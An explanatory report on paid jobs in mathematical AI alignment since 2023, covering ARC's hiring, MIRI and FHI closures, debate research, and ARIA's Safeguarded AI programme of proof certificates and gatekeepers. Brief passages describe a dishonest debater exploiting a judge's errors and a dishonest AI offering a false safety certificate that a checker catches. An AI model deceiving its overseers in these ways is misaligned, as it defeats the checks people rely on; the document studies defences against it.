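# Paid positions for mathematical and formal alignment research since 2023

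## What counts as a paid position in mathematical alignment research, and how few were there at the end of 2023?

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Most people who work on it run experiments in which they train and test language models. A much smaller group works with definitions and proofs. Its members come from mathematics, physics, theoretical computer science and formal methods. Formal methods are techniques for describing a system mathematically and proving, usually with proof-checking software, that it has a stated property. Since 2023 a few institutions have again offered people from these fields money to work on alignment, including the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder in the UK.

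*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that the current emphasis tends to fall on behaviour. It defines a specification as a precise definition of what a system should do, and verification as giving reasons or guarantees that the system meets it. It also warns that other authors use these words differently. This affects job counts because someone who proves programs correct has always done verification, but may be called an "alignment researcher" only when a new funder starts paying for the work.

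Here, a theorist is someone whose employer or funder pays mainly for definitions, theorems, algorithms with proofs, or machine-checked proofs. The contrast with experimental work is easiest to see in a proposal that has received both kinds of work, such as debate. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues suggested debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, decides which is right.

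Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which reports experiments with 507 people. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology, and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue over each pair. The judges picked a statement, read the debate and picked again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It started low partly because the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. Judges who heard from a single AI adviser instead did not improve. Results were mixed when language models were the judges. In one setting, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance (p = .068).

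*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) examines how many human judgements a debate needs as the task gets longer, a question that experiments could not settle with any number of participants. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras model the two debaters and the verifier as idealised computers, and human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to a query. For a protocol to work, the honest debater must win with a probability fixed above one half whatever the opponent does, even if the opponent has unlimited computing time. They prove that if a task takes T steps and S units of memory, there is a protocol in which the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps and the verifier on the order of S log T, while the number of questions put to humans stays constant however large T becomes.

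In their example, one model drafts a long legal contract and argues that it is sound, the other looks for a faulty step, and a human rater reads a fixed number of sentences however long the contract is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the result to human judgements that vary at random, and wrote the main theorem of that part in Lean 4, a programming language whose software checks each step of a proof.

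A theorem of this kind covers every task that fits the model, which no experiment can do, but it doesn't show whether real tasks fit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state one condition, that the debaters can write out reasoning that a careful human could have checked. The model also treats human answers as independent random draws, whose noise averages out when the debate is repeated, but people who share a prejudice do not err independently. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 theoretical analysis by Voudouris and colleagues in which a judge's systematic errors let a dishonest debater win. Theoretical and experimental work therefore inform each other, but they require different training, and an employer who wants one will often have no use for the other.

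### Kinds of paid place

"Position" covers arrangements that differ a good deal in what they offer. The table gives the usual case; individual contracts vary.

| Kind of place | Length | Security | Who chooses the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent salaried post | No end date | Lasts while the employer has money and believes in the work | The employer sets the agenda, the researcher works within it |
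| Fixed-term postdoc on a grant | One to three years | Good until the end date, none after it | Mostly the professor who holds the grant |
| Personal grant | A few months to two years | Each renewal needs a new application | The researcher, within the proposal |
| Visiting post | Weeks to a few months | None, though an offer may follow | The host |
| Fellowship or training place | A few months, or a whole doctorate | A stipend until the end date | A mentor, or the fellow with a mentor's advice |
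| Prize contest | No contract | Money only for a winning answer | The organiser sets the question, the entrant chooses the method |

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has used several of these together. In its 2023 advert, *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, it offered visiting posts of one to three months to assess people for full-time jobs, and expected to invite about half of the visitors to stay. It would hire people directly into full-time jobs only if they had a visible research record. A visit to ARC is therefore designed to be more like a long job interview than an academic sabbatical. Some visits are shorter. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) is a first-person account of two weeks there, at the invitation of a physics postdoc.

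Training positions can pay well. In early 2022, Alignment Research Center's *ARC is hiring!* offered interns $15,000 a month, equivalent to $180,000 a year, which was within the range ARC then advertised for full-time staff. But interns had no assurance of continued pay. Prizes suit only a narrow class of problem. ARC considered its open questions on matrix completion (filling in the missing entries of a table of numbers under given constraints) fit for prizes because they were unusually hard, self-contained and well posed. It said that much of its other research fell between fully formal problems and informal questions. Much of a theorist's work in a young field is deciding what the questions should be, and it is hard for an outsider to win a prize for that.

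A "permanent" position has no end date in its contract, but it is not necessarily secure. A postdoc with two years left on a contract may be safer than a salaried researcher whose directors have lost faith in the research. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) writes that a little over a month after his employer closed his whole research team, he had no job and no grant. The decision process, followed by applications, had taken up much of his research time that year.

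This report counts a position when a funder pays one person, at least half time over twelve months, to do a theorist's work on a problem that the funder describes as AI safety or alignment. A ten-week visitor does not count, and neither does a professor who spends one day a week on a grant. Their time is still counted in person-years, one person-year being one person paid full time for one year. Company staff count on the same terms; the debate theorem's three authors, for example, all worked at Google DeepMind.

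Relying on the funder's description means counting old work under a new label and leaving out a logician whose results would help with alignment but whose grant is for something else. The alternative would be to judge, paper by paper, what really helps, and specialists disagree about that. Even with a clear rule, the counts are imprecise. In the comments on *shallow review of technical ai safety 2024*, a survey of research groups, a member of one small theory group replaced its estimated staff of "1-10" with 2, averaged over the year. In a field this small, an error of that size could noticeably change the total.

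### The openings of 2022 and 2023

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. When ARC first advertised jobs, it had two research staff, Christiano and Mark Xu, and wanted one or two more. It planned to start interviewing on January 3, 2022, and said it hoped to grow significantly over the next few years. It asked for people who could design algorithms, prove theorems or formalise concepts, and did not require a background in alignment.

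The Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened its next general hiring round in June 2023. Its theory team had three permanent members, Christiano, Xu and Jacob Hilton, and had recently had between zero and three temporary members at a time. The permanent team had grown by one in about a year and a half. ARC wrote that its research had run into concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and that it now had more need of people trained in mathematics, physics or computer science, whether or not they had worked on alignment. Applicants had a three-hour take-home test of mathematical and computing puzzles, a short phone call and a day on site. ARC paused hiring in January 2024, saying that it expected to reopen in the second half of the year and did not plan to process expressions of interest until then.

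Older employers were shrinking in the same months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had centred its work on foundational theory in 2013, but it did not try to expand its theory team in 2021 or 2022. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) ranked policy and communications above research. According to MIRI, it parted with the team at the end of June 2024. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which focused more on philosophy than on proving theorems, had been under a hiring and fundraising freeze since 2020. According to the institute, its faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on April 16, 2024.

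These documents name eight people who held such positions at the end of 2023: three permanent staff at ARC, the three DeepMind authors, and Demski and Scott Garrabrant at MIRI, whose team still existed. ARC's temporary places add at most three person-years a year. Eight is probably a minimum, though it assumes that all three DeepMind authors gave at least half their time to such work. It leaves out university researchers, people on personal grants and any unnamed colleagues of Demski's, so the true figure could well be several times higher. Even so, a mathematician looking for an advertised post in January 2024 would have found ARC's round closed and MIRI turning to other work.

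### Telling a labour market from a set of niches

More positions would not by themselves make a career. In a labour market, someone who loses a post can offer the same skill to another employer. A niche post exists because one funder believes in one research plan, and if the funder stops believing in it, there may be no other employer who wants the skill. Thirty posts in six unrelated niches could therefore be worse for a young theorist than fifteen posts among which people can move. Five tests help to distinguish a labour market from a niche.

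A job market in this field would mean that several independent employers want the same people. Strong evidence would be two funders competing for one candidate, or a series of job adverts that the same complexity theorist could answer. It would count against a market if one employer needed category theorists, another needed specialists in probability and a third needed engineers who write machine-checked proofs, with little overlap among the applicants. The employers' funding must also be independent, so five institutes that depend on one foundation count as a single employer.

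A market should also produce recurring vacancies, because people leave and employers replace them, whereas a niche may fill its places once and then close. ARC's record is hard to interpret on this point. It hired in early 2022 and in mid-2023, then paused in January 2024. Alignment Research Center's *Researcher (expression of interest)* shows that it paused again in April 2025. A pause can mean that the money or the interest has run out, or only that a team of three has no time to supervise newcomers. It would be more useful to know whether hiring resumes and whether anyone gets a job when it does.

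How long a post lasts also matters, but length alone proves little. The Future of Humanity Institute lasted nineteen years, and its last staff still lost their contracts because of a single faculty decision. A post would count for more if it survived a change of funder, for example through a second grant from a different source or because a university put the researcher on its own payroll when the first grant ended. It would be a bad sign if all the contracts expired in the same month as the programme behind them.

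Movement between jobs is harder to observe, because people seldom announce why they left. Moves from one theory employer to another would show a market, as would promotions from visitor to staff member or from postdoc to group leader. Moves out of theory should be counted separately. MIRI reported that Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. That was a promotion by most standards, and it suggests that a theorist's reputation is valued elsewhere, but it does not show that another employer wanted to hire him to do theory. If most people who leave go into government, into experimental work at AI companies or back to ordinary mathematics, the theory posts are a stage in some other career.

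The last test is pay, since employers competing for the same people raise their offers or improve other terms. ARC advertised $150,000 to $400,000 in both early 2022 and June 2023, which suggests no upward pressure, though a range that wide could hide large changes in what individuals received. Rising pay would not prove that employers of alignment theorists were competing with each other either. AI companies bid for mathematically able people of every sort, and an organisation with no rival in alignment theory may still have to match them. An employer raising an offer because another employer of theorists had made one would be stronger evidence. Salaries that follow a university scale or a fixed grant budget, whatever other theory employers offer, would be evidence against such competition.

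## What did ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme ask mathematicians to build?

ARIA has run its Safeguarded AI research programme since mid-2024. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, wanted AI systems to have numerical safety guarantees. ARIA compared these to the guarantees people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation.

Developers mostly assess an AI model by asking it questions and looking at the answers. Dalrymple (2024) argues in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, that such tests cover a finite set of questions, so a clean result gives little assurance about prompts nobody tried. He asked for a statement that the chance of the system doing something unsafe stays below a stated percentage for every plausible state of the world when it goes live. Sampling alone can't establish this, so he turned to mathematicians.

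### From world model to gatekeeper

One application Dalrymple suggests is an electricity grid, where an AI controller would decide from moment to moment how much power each station produces.

The work starts with a world model, a mathematical description of the environment in which the AI system acts. For the grid, it would cover the power lines, demand, the weather and the effect of each command. Engineers would write it with AI assistants that extract equations and data from papers and measurements. People would review every change, as programmers review each other's code, because every later step relies on the model being true. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) adds that the model can leave out whatever is irrelevant to safety.

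The specification defines which outcomes in that modelled world are acceptable. Dalrymple's sample specification requires a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that anyone comes to harm with the AI controller running who would have escaped harm if it had done nothing. He wanted groups of affected people to deliberate and decide how much risk is acceptable.

The controller would be a neural network. A training loop similar to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward, would adapt a powerful general model until its behaviour became easy to verify. Whenever a proof attempt found a situation where the controller broke the specification, the loop would add that situation to the training data.

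Another AI system would then search for a proof certificate, a mathematical object showing that the controller meets the specification within the world model. Such a certificate is hard to find but quick to check. A small program, itself proved correct, would check it, so the people running the grid would not have to trust the AI that trained the controller or the one that found the proof. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker.

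Under the gatekeeper arrangement, the controller can act only if the checker accepts the certificate. The arrangement would continue after deployment, with software comparing incoming measurements against the world model and raising an alarm when they diverge. In one design, the verifier also confirms before each action that a simple backup controller could still return the grid to a safe state afterwards. If that check fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over.

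Dalrymple and colleagues call any AI system with a world model, a specification and a verifier of this kind "guaranteed safe". Their definition doesn't require a formal proof. The verifier may instead supply an upper bound on the chance of a violation, or an estimate that approaches such a bound as computing time grows. They rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10, put ordinary testing near the bottom, and say strong guarantees begin at level 8. Even at the top level, a proof that the chance of failure is zero holds only within the world model.

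### A certificate in numbers

Suppose a machine is running 2 degrees above its resting temperature. Each minute it cools by one degree with probability 0.6 or warms by one degree with probability 0.4. It switches off safely if it reaches its resting temperature and fails if it reaches 10 degrees above it. How likely is it to fail?

The temperature can wander up and down for any length of time, so there are infinitely many possible histories and nobody can go through them one by one. A certificate makes that unnecessary. Here it is a function V that gives each temperature x the number V(x) = 1.5^x, which grows quickly towards the danger point. The average value of V one minute later is

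0.6 × 1.5^(x−1) + 0.4 × 1.5^(x+1) = 1.5^x × (0.4 + 0.6) = 1.5^x.

So the average of V stays at its starting value, 1.5^2 = 2.25, however long the machine runs. When the machine fails, V equals 1.5^10, about 57.7. If it fails with probability p, the failures contribute 57.7 × p to the average, and the other outcomes can't reduce this because V is never negative. Therefore 57.7 × p is at most 2.25, and p is at most 3.9%.

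The exact chance is about 2.2%. The bound is too high because it leaves out the value V = 1 that remains when the machine switches off safely. Subtracting 1 from V everywhere corrects this, and the same argument then gives 2.2%. In general, any V that is never negative and whose average never rises in a single step gives the bound V(2) / V(10). Mathematicians call such a function a supermartingale, and Dalrymple listed certificates of this family among those the programme might use.

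| Proposed V(x) | Average of V after one step | Checker's verdict | Bound on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4^x | Falls by about 1% | Accept | 6.8% |
| 1.5^x | Unchanged | Accept | 3.9% |
| 1.5^x − 1 | Unchanged | Accept | 2.2% |
| 2^x | Rises by 10% | Reject | None (the formula would give 0.4%) |

The rejected proposal shows why the source of a certificate doesn't matter. An unreliable or dishonest AI could offer 2^x to support a failure rate of 0.4%, far below the true rate, and one line of arithmetic would expose the error. The check looks only one step ahead from each temperature and never follows the machine to the end of its run. Finding a good V means choosing from infinitely many functions. In this example, a quadratic equation gives the number 1.5, but for a grid with thousands of interacting parts no such equation is available, and a person or an AI system has to guess the form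 of the function.

Checking still takes work, because the one-step condition must hold in every state. For the machine, that means checking nine temperatures. A system with 50 on/off switches has about a million billion states, so its checker has to reason about whole classes of states at once.

### One language for many kinds of system

A checker can only relate a certificate to a controller, a specification and a world model if all of them are written in a language with exact rules. The theory strand had to define that language. In the strand's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (April 2024), ARIA asked for a syntax, the rules for building expressions, and a formal semantics, which assigns each expression its mathematical meaning. ARIA wanted a single definition as long as a dissertation, which software teams would later turn into a working system. It did not want the theorists to write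 that software, apart from small experiments.

The electricity grid is hard to model in one language because its parts require different kinds of mathematics. Switches are discrete, either open or closed. Voltages vary continuously, and engineers describe them with differential equations. Wind is random, with odds that can be estimated from records, while the odds of a human operator's decisions may be unknown. Each of these has its own specialists and notation, and ARIA wanted models from all of them to fit together.

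In its call, ARIA asked for models that can combine three kinds of uncertainty. Stochasticity is randomness with known odds. Nondeterminism is a set of possibilities with no odds attached. Partiality means that a process may never return a result. ARIA suggested credal sets as a baseline for combining the first two. A credal set is a collection of probability distributions used in place of a single one. For example, if the chance of a failure could be anything between 1% and 3%, a proof has to hold for every value in that range.

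Combining them well is an open mathematical problem. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin, an operator calls heads or tails for reasons that nobody can model, and the system fails if the two match. If the operator calls first, the chance of failure is one half. If the coin lands first and the operator's call may depend on it, the chance could be anything from 0 to 1. The existing constructions that Dalrymple cited always allow a later choice to depend on an earlier toss, so swapping two lines of a model can change its answer even when the real events are unrelated. Participants in the programme's first workshop, in December 2023, asked for a construction without this defect.

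The language also had to support placing models side by side with a shared boundary, feeding one model's output into another, and treating models as alternative modes that a system switches between. It should allow a proof that a simple model is a safe simplification of a detailed one. A small change to a model should require only a small change to the proofs. The language should also handle neural networks with 100 million parameters without treating them as black boxes.

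ARIA hoped to meet these demands with category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects, the arrows between them, and what happens when one arrow follows another. The objects might be sets of possible states, and the arrows might be processes that turn one state into the next. A theorem proved only from the rules for joining arrows holds for any kind of process that obeys those rules, whether random, continuous or digital. Many category theorists draw their proofs as string diagrams, in which boxes stand for processes and wires stand for what passes between them.

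Nora Ammann, the current director, repeated the bet in May 2026, after the programme had changed course. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis, she argues that circuits, Petri nets (diagrams of tokens moving through a process) and hybrid automata (machines that switch between continuous motions) are all diagrams in the categorical sense, so a single foundation can support them. This is a good reason to expect a common notation but a weaker reason to expect easier proofs, because an equation that is hard to bound stays hard in any notation. The gain would have to come from composition, where proofs about large systems reuse proofs about their parts.

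The call welcomed other approaches, but the projects ARIA funded reflect its preference for category theory. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists 22 theory projects by its Creators, ARIA's word for the people and teams it funds. At least nine of the titles name a concept from category theory. Other projects concern probabilistic programs, Petri nets or the verification of neural networks. ARIA did not expect any one Creator to know all of these subjects, and it thought part of the problem was that the specialists did not know each other's abstractions.

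### What funded Creators have proved

The result closest to practical use concerns computer chips. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) was partly funded by Safeguarded AI. Model checking establishes whether every possible run of a system obeys a rule about its behaviour over time. In the paper's example, a circuit repeatedly fills a buffer with data packets and empties it, and the rule is that the buffer must never stop returning to both full and empty.

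They train a small neural network to assign each state of the circuit a number, called its rank. An automaton, a simple imaginary machine, runs alongside the circuit and tracks possible violations, such as a run in which the buffer never fills after some point. The rank must never rise, and it must drop each time the automaton records another step of the suspected violation. Because the rank cannot keep dropping for ever, no violation can continue for ever. In the buffer example, the rank is in effect a countdown to the next time the buffer fills. They train the network on random runs, then use a solver to search all possible single steps for one that breaks these conditions. If there is none, the proof is complete. Otherwise, they add the step the solver found to the training data.

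Giacobbe and colleagues tried the method on 194 tasks from ten hardware designs, allowing five hours per task. It solved 180, while the better of two commercial tools solved 156 and the two leading academic tools solved 117 and 57. The method failed all ten tasks from the video controller design because training stalled, but the better commercial tool solved them all. Giacobbe and colleagues caution that the benchmarks may not represent other workloads.

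Checking took longer than training on 97% of the tasks, even though the networks were tiny, with hidden layers of eight and five neurons. Larger networks would probably make this bottleneck worse. The result is consistent with the claim by Giacobbe and colleagues that checking a certificate is much simpler than solving the original model-checking problem, and their lead over the established tools supports that claim.

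This work is still far from verifying a deployed AI system. The neural network serves as the proof that a circuit is correct. Circuits suit the method because engineers already have an exact description of what each one does, so the proof doesn't need a separate world model that could be wrong. The proof may not hold for a physical chip that differs from the design.

Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who hold separate ARIA grants, work on composition. For physical systems, they start from the Lyapunov function, which *Dynamical Systems as Functorial Realisations of Abstract Evolution Shapes* (2026) describes as an energy-like quantity that measures deviation from the desired states. If this quantity never rises as the system moves, a system that starts close to the desired states stays close to them, and one can show this without solving the equations of motion. The function V in the machine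 example plays a similar role for a random process. *Categorical Lyapunov Theory I* (2025) had already recast the classical theory in categorical terms.

Large systems are difficult because a part usually behaves well only if its neighbours do. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) gives each component an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. For example, a generator might hold its frequency within limits as long as demand stays below 100 megawatts, while a device holds demand below 100 megawatts as long as the frequency is within limits. Each guarantee relies on the other, but the reasoning is not circular because each component's output depends only on its present state. If both start in a safe state, both send acceptable signals, so both are still safe at the next step, and the same argument applies to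 every later step.

Capucci and Myers prove a general rule of this kind. If each component has a certificate, and the wiring ensures that the components' guarantees, together with the whole system's assumptions about its surroundings, imply every component's assumptions, then the whole system has a certificate too. A second rule transfers a certificate from a simplified model to the detailed system it simplifies. Their framework covers digital machines, processes with randomness and hidden states, and differential equations with inputs. For the equations, it gives a way to combine Lyapunov functions for systems that face outside disturbances.

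One question from the December 2023 workshop was whether safety proofs for components could yield a safety proof for the whole. For these systems, the theory strand has found that they can. However, Capucci and Myers leave practical implementation to future work, and someone still has to find a certificate for each component. Large neural networks are a difficult case because their parts do not come with known assumptions and guarantees.

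They build on a framework by Libkind and Myers (2025), which is closer to the common language that ARIA asked for. Capucci and Myers say its main contention is that one algebraic structure describes both how many sorts of dynamical systems connect and how a coarse model relates to a detailed one. This groundwork describes how to put models together but doesn't certify anything about any particular system, so it is further from a deployed AI than either of the other results.

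### Objections to proof-based safety

The proposal's advocates discuss most of its difficulties at length. The most basic is that the world model may be wrong. Suppose the machine above actually warms with probability 0.45 instead of 0.4. The certificate 1.5^x still passes because the check uses only the model, but the real machine fails 7.7% of the time, about twice the certified limit. The model can also be wrong because it leaves out physical details. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting properties of the underlying hardware.

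Their first reply is that the model should include its own uncertainty. If the engineers allow for any chance of warming up to 0.45, even one that changes from minute to minute, the function (11/9)^x − 1 passes the check in every case and gives a bound of 7.7%. This guarantee is weaker, but it holds for the real machine. Guarantees also weaken over time. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a proven guarantee holds in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, this comes to about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

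They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models of the world are possible. That is less convincing, because the AI's knowledge might sit in its weights in a form that no human can audit, and the safety plan depends on auditing. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. They would represent people by a set of possible behaviours and require the proof to cover all of them, but less can be proved as the set gets wider.

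Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down where a regulator can dispute them. This is an advantage over a test report whose assumptions stay hidden, but it doesn't make the assumptions more accurate.

The second difficulty is defining harm. According to Shallow Review's survey entry *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, the approach requires researchers to "solve ontology", which roughly means tying human concepts to the terms of a formal model. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the listener, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable stand-in for harm may work until a capable system starts optimising against it.

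Dalrymple's sample specification has such a gap because it counts only harm to people who would have been safe had the AI done nothing. If a power grid would black out without its AI controller, and the blackout would harm some patients, the specification doesn't count any harm the controller does to those patients. A different baseline would close this gap but might create another.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should do, that better AI could suggest and criticise specifications, and that many useful specifications are narrow. Proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot make any of a list of pathogens requires no general definition of harm. A self-driving car can have a precise rule against collisions even if nobody can define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly. The narrow cases are the best part of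 this answer. They support proof-based safety for particular machines, but do little to show how to specify safety for general-purpose assistants, the product that most AI companies sell.

Scale is the third problem. Formal verification is laborious even for fairly simple computer programs. ARIA wanted its language to handle networks with 100 million parameters, but the networks that Giacobbe and colleagues checked had 13 hidden neurons. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI systems working only inside a theorem prover will take over most of the labour. They also suggest training networks into forms that are easier to verify, or replacing them with ordinary code.

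The backup design is another way to avoid the problem, because it needs no proof about the large network. The verifier only has to show that, after the network's next action, a much simpler controller could still recover. This suits a grid or a vehicle, where engineers can say what a safe state is and how to return to it. It is much less useful when an action takes effect immediately and can't be reversed, as when an AI system publishes dangerous information.

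## What jobs did the ARIA money create, and what happened when the programme changed course?

Secondary reports put the theory strand's 22 grants at about £3.5m in total, or 6% of the £59m that ARIA set aside for Safeguarded AI. ARIA's project list gives names and titles but no sums, so the figure is unconfirmed.

ARIA offered about four times as much for software. It made £14.2m available for three to six teams, according to *ARIA*, a notice from Innovate UK Business Connect, a network that publicises research funding. Some teams would write the programs that store models and check proofs, and others would design the tools that people and AI assistants would use to work on them. The projects would last 27 or 30 months, but ARIA could stop them after 12.

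Another six teams work on social and legal questions, such as whose preferences a safety specification should reflect. Most come from law, economics, policy and philosophy. One, led by Markus Brill at the University of Warwick, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of turning many people's preferences into one decision, so it may well employ a theorist. Nine more teams received grants in 2025 to try the programme's methods in particular industries. ARIA never gave out the largest single award, £18m for machine learning.

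| Strand | Money | Awards | Average award | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | About £3.5m (unconfirmed) | 22 | £159,000 | 15 active and 7 closed in August 2026 |
| Software and interfaces | £14.2m | 3–6 planned | £2.4m–£4.7m | Continues; ARIA later added money for tooling |
| Machine learning | £18m | 1 planned | £18m | Cancelled in November 2025 |
| Cybersecurity | £22m | 8 | £2.75m | Funding ends in November 2027 |

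### Who holds the theory grants

University staff lead 16 of the 22 theory projects. Oxford has three, University College London has two (one shared with Cornell), and Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia has two. Two recipients, David Corfield and Matteo Capucci, are independent researchers. The other four grants went to small organisations: Topos Research UK, the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification, the company Hashberg, and the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience, where Vanessa Kosoy works on a learning theory of AI safety.

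ARIA has not said how many of these people had worked on AI safety before. Kosoy clearly had, but most of the others seem to be established academics who added a project, because their project titles continue older lines of research. Computer scientists studied Petri nets, event structures and probabilistic programs long before anyone funded this work for AI safety. The University of Oxford's *ARIA-funded research projects set to facilitate advancements in AI*, for example, describes Alessandro Abate's project as building on the established study of how to construct certificates.

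Such a grant changes the topic of some of a permanent professor's work but does not create a post for them. Most of the new jobs are for postdocs whom the professor hires. Oxford's announcement names three professors and no postdocs, which is normal for a university press notice but makes the jobs hard to count.

Some people have also led or co-led more than one project, so adding up grants overstates the number of people involved. Nobuko Yoshida of Oxford led a theory project and co-leads an applications project. Mirco Giacobbe of Birmingham, whose work on checking computer chips came out of the programme, leads a theory project and co-leads one of the six social and legal projects.

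### From grants to person-years

Oxford received £682,000 for Sam Staton's project on categorical probability, £234,000 for Abate's project and £85,000 for Yoshida's. Any estimate based on these sums must be rough, because the university first reported Staton's grant as £480,000 and corrected it in January 2025. The £202,000 difference is larger than the average theory grant.

The number of posts the grant could fund depends on the full yearly cost of a postdoc. This is well above the salary, since the grant also has to cover pension contributions, payroll tax and part of the university's buildings and administration. Oxford's announcement doesn't give this cost, so the table below uses three assumed values. It also counts the whole grant as spending on postdocs, although some of it probably pays for travel, equipment and the professors' own time.

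| Grant | Person-years at £80,000 | At £100,000 | At £125,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staton, £682,000 | 8.5 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| Abate, £234,000 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Yoshida, £85,000 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| All 22 theory grants, about £3.5m | 44 | 35 | 28 |

At the middle value, Yoshida's grant would pay one postdoc for about ten months, and Staton's could support two people for more than three years. The 19 grants outside Oxford total about £2.5m. They average £131,000 each, enough to pay one person for roughly 16 months.

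The programme runs for about three and a half years, from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, so 35 person-years average out to ten full-time posts. The number was probably higher near the start and is lower now that seven projects have closed. Ten posts would be a large addition to a field in which published documents name only eight people at the end of 2023. But a list of 22 projects makes the addition look larger than it is, because the average project pays for less than half a person at a time.

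The estimate is least reliable for independent researchers. They have no university overheads, so £100,000 could pay for much more than a year of work. The grant is also more likely to be their whole income, so it creates a job where a professor's grant may not, and they have more to lose when it ends.

By August 2026, ARIA had marked 15 of the theory projects as active and seven as closed. The closed projects were three of the four held by small organisations and four of the 16 held by universities. Both projects held by independents were still active. With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance. The closed projects may also have simply run until their money was spent, rather than being cut short by ARIA. At Oxford, the smallest of the three grants has closed and the two larger ones are still active, which is consistent with that explanation.

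### The £18m award that nobody received

The machine-learning strand would have created the programme's largest employer. For the strand's first phase, ARIA (2025) offered to pay up to five teams, each with one or two full-time staff, to spend three and a half months writing a full proposal, which is at most three person-years of work in total. One organisation would then receive £18m to spend in 2026 and 2027, five times the estimated cost of all the theory grants.

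ARIA wanted a non-profit organisation based in the UK, with strong protection against the theft of its models and a board whose only duty was to see that its AI served humanity. Universities and for-profit companies could not run it themselves, but they could set up a separate non-profit to do so. Applicants had to write 30 to 50 pages and show that other funders would add at least £3.6m. ARIA also encouraged them to name people they would hire, ideally with letters from those people agreeing to join. The deadline was October 1, 2025, and ARIA planned to tell applicants the result on November 17.

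ARIA stopped the competition instead. Dalrymple, then still the programme's director, explained why in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on November 28, 2025. He said that every leading AI model released over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests how long a task AI models can complete, supported this for the last four or five models. He now expected that many of the abilities the £18m team was supposed to develop would arrive soon without ARIA's help.

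By Dalrymple's account, the decision was quick. Close to the deadline, he told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, that he would probably not select any team. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was possible, but he agreed, and so did ARIA's chief executive when they called him.

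Dalrymple's argument is convincing for machine learning. AI companies were already spending far more than £18m on models that write code and proofs, and a new non-profit would have needed months to recruit. The argument is weaker for the theory strand, since a better AI prover still needs a precise language for stating a claim about a power grid. ARIA kept the theory strand and said that contracts, funding and objectives for the people working on the toolkit would stay the same.

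Still, an £18m plan with a published timetable ended after a few conversations among people who all thought they were acting sensibly. This hurt applicants who had spent months finding partners, funders and future colleagues. ARIA regards its freedom to change direction as a strength, and it may produce better research, but it makes a job on a programme like this a poor basis for planning a career.

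### From power grids to cybersecurity

The applications strand changed next. Its first phase paid nine teams, two of them at Oxford. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, Yoshida and Dave Parker lead one that uses probabilistic models to check AI systems for managing business processes. The announcement names two research associates on the project, Adrián Puerto Aubel and Joseph Paulus, a rare case where ARIA money can be matched to particular junior staff. The second Oxford team, in engineering, works on coordinating millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries to help balance the British power grid.

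ARIA had planned a second phase in which it would choose two to four application areas in July 2026 and pay teams to build working products in them. It dropped that phase in 2026. It let the first-phase projects run to their planned end and said it might extend a few that had done exceptionally well.

ARIA originally wanted to show that companies could earn money from powerful AI without giving everyone access to it. They would use the AI internally to build narrow products with safety guarantees, such as a grid controller. This plan made sense only if developers might hold back AI that people could also use to do serious harm. ARIA changed course because it concluded that progress had already disproved that assumption. In the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann added that governments had become less likely to agree soon on a gatekeeper for powerful AI, so she would concentrate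 on making society more resilient to it.

Cybersecurity suited the new aim. Dalrymple had already suggested a formally verified firewall in the November interview. He said that power stations and air traffic control now use the internet to send data that once travelled on dedicated wires, and that AI gives more people the skill to attack those connections. He also expected quicker results from software than from physical industries.

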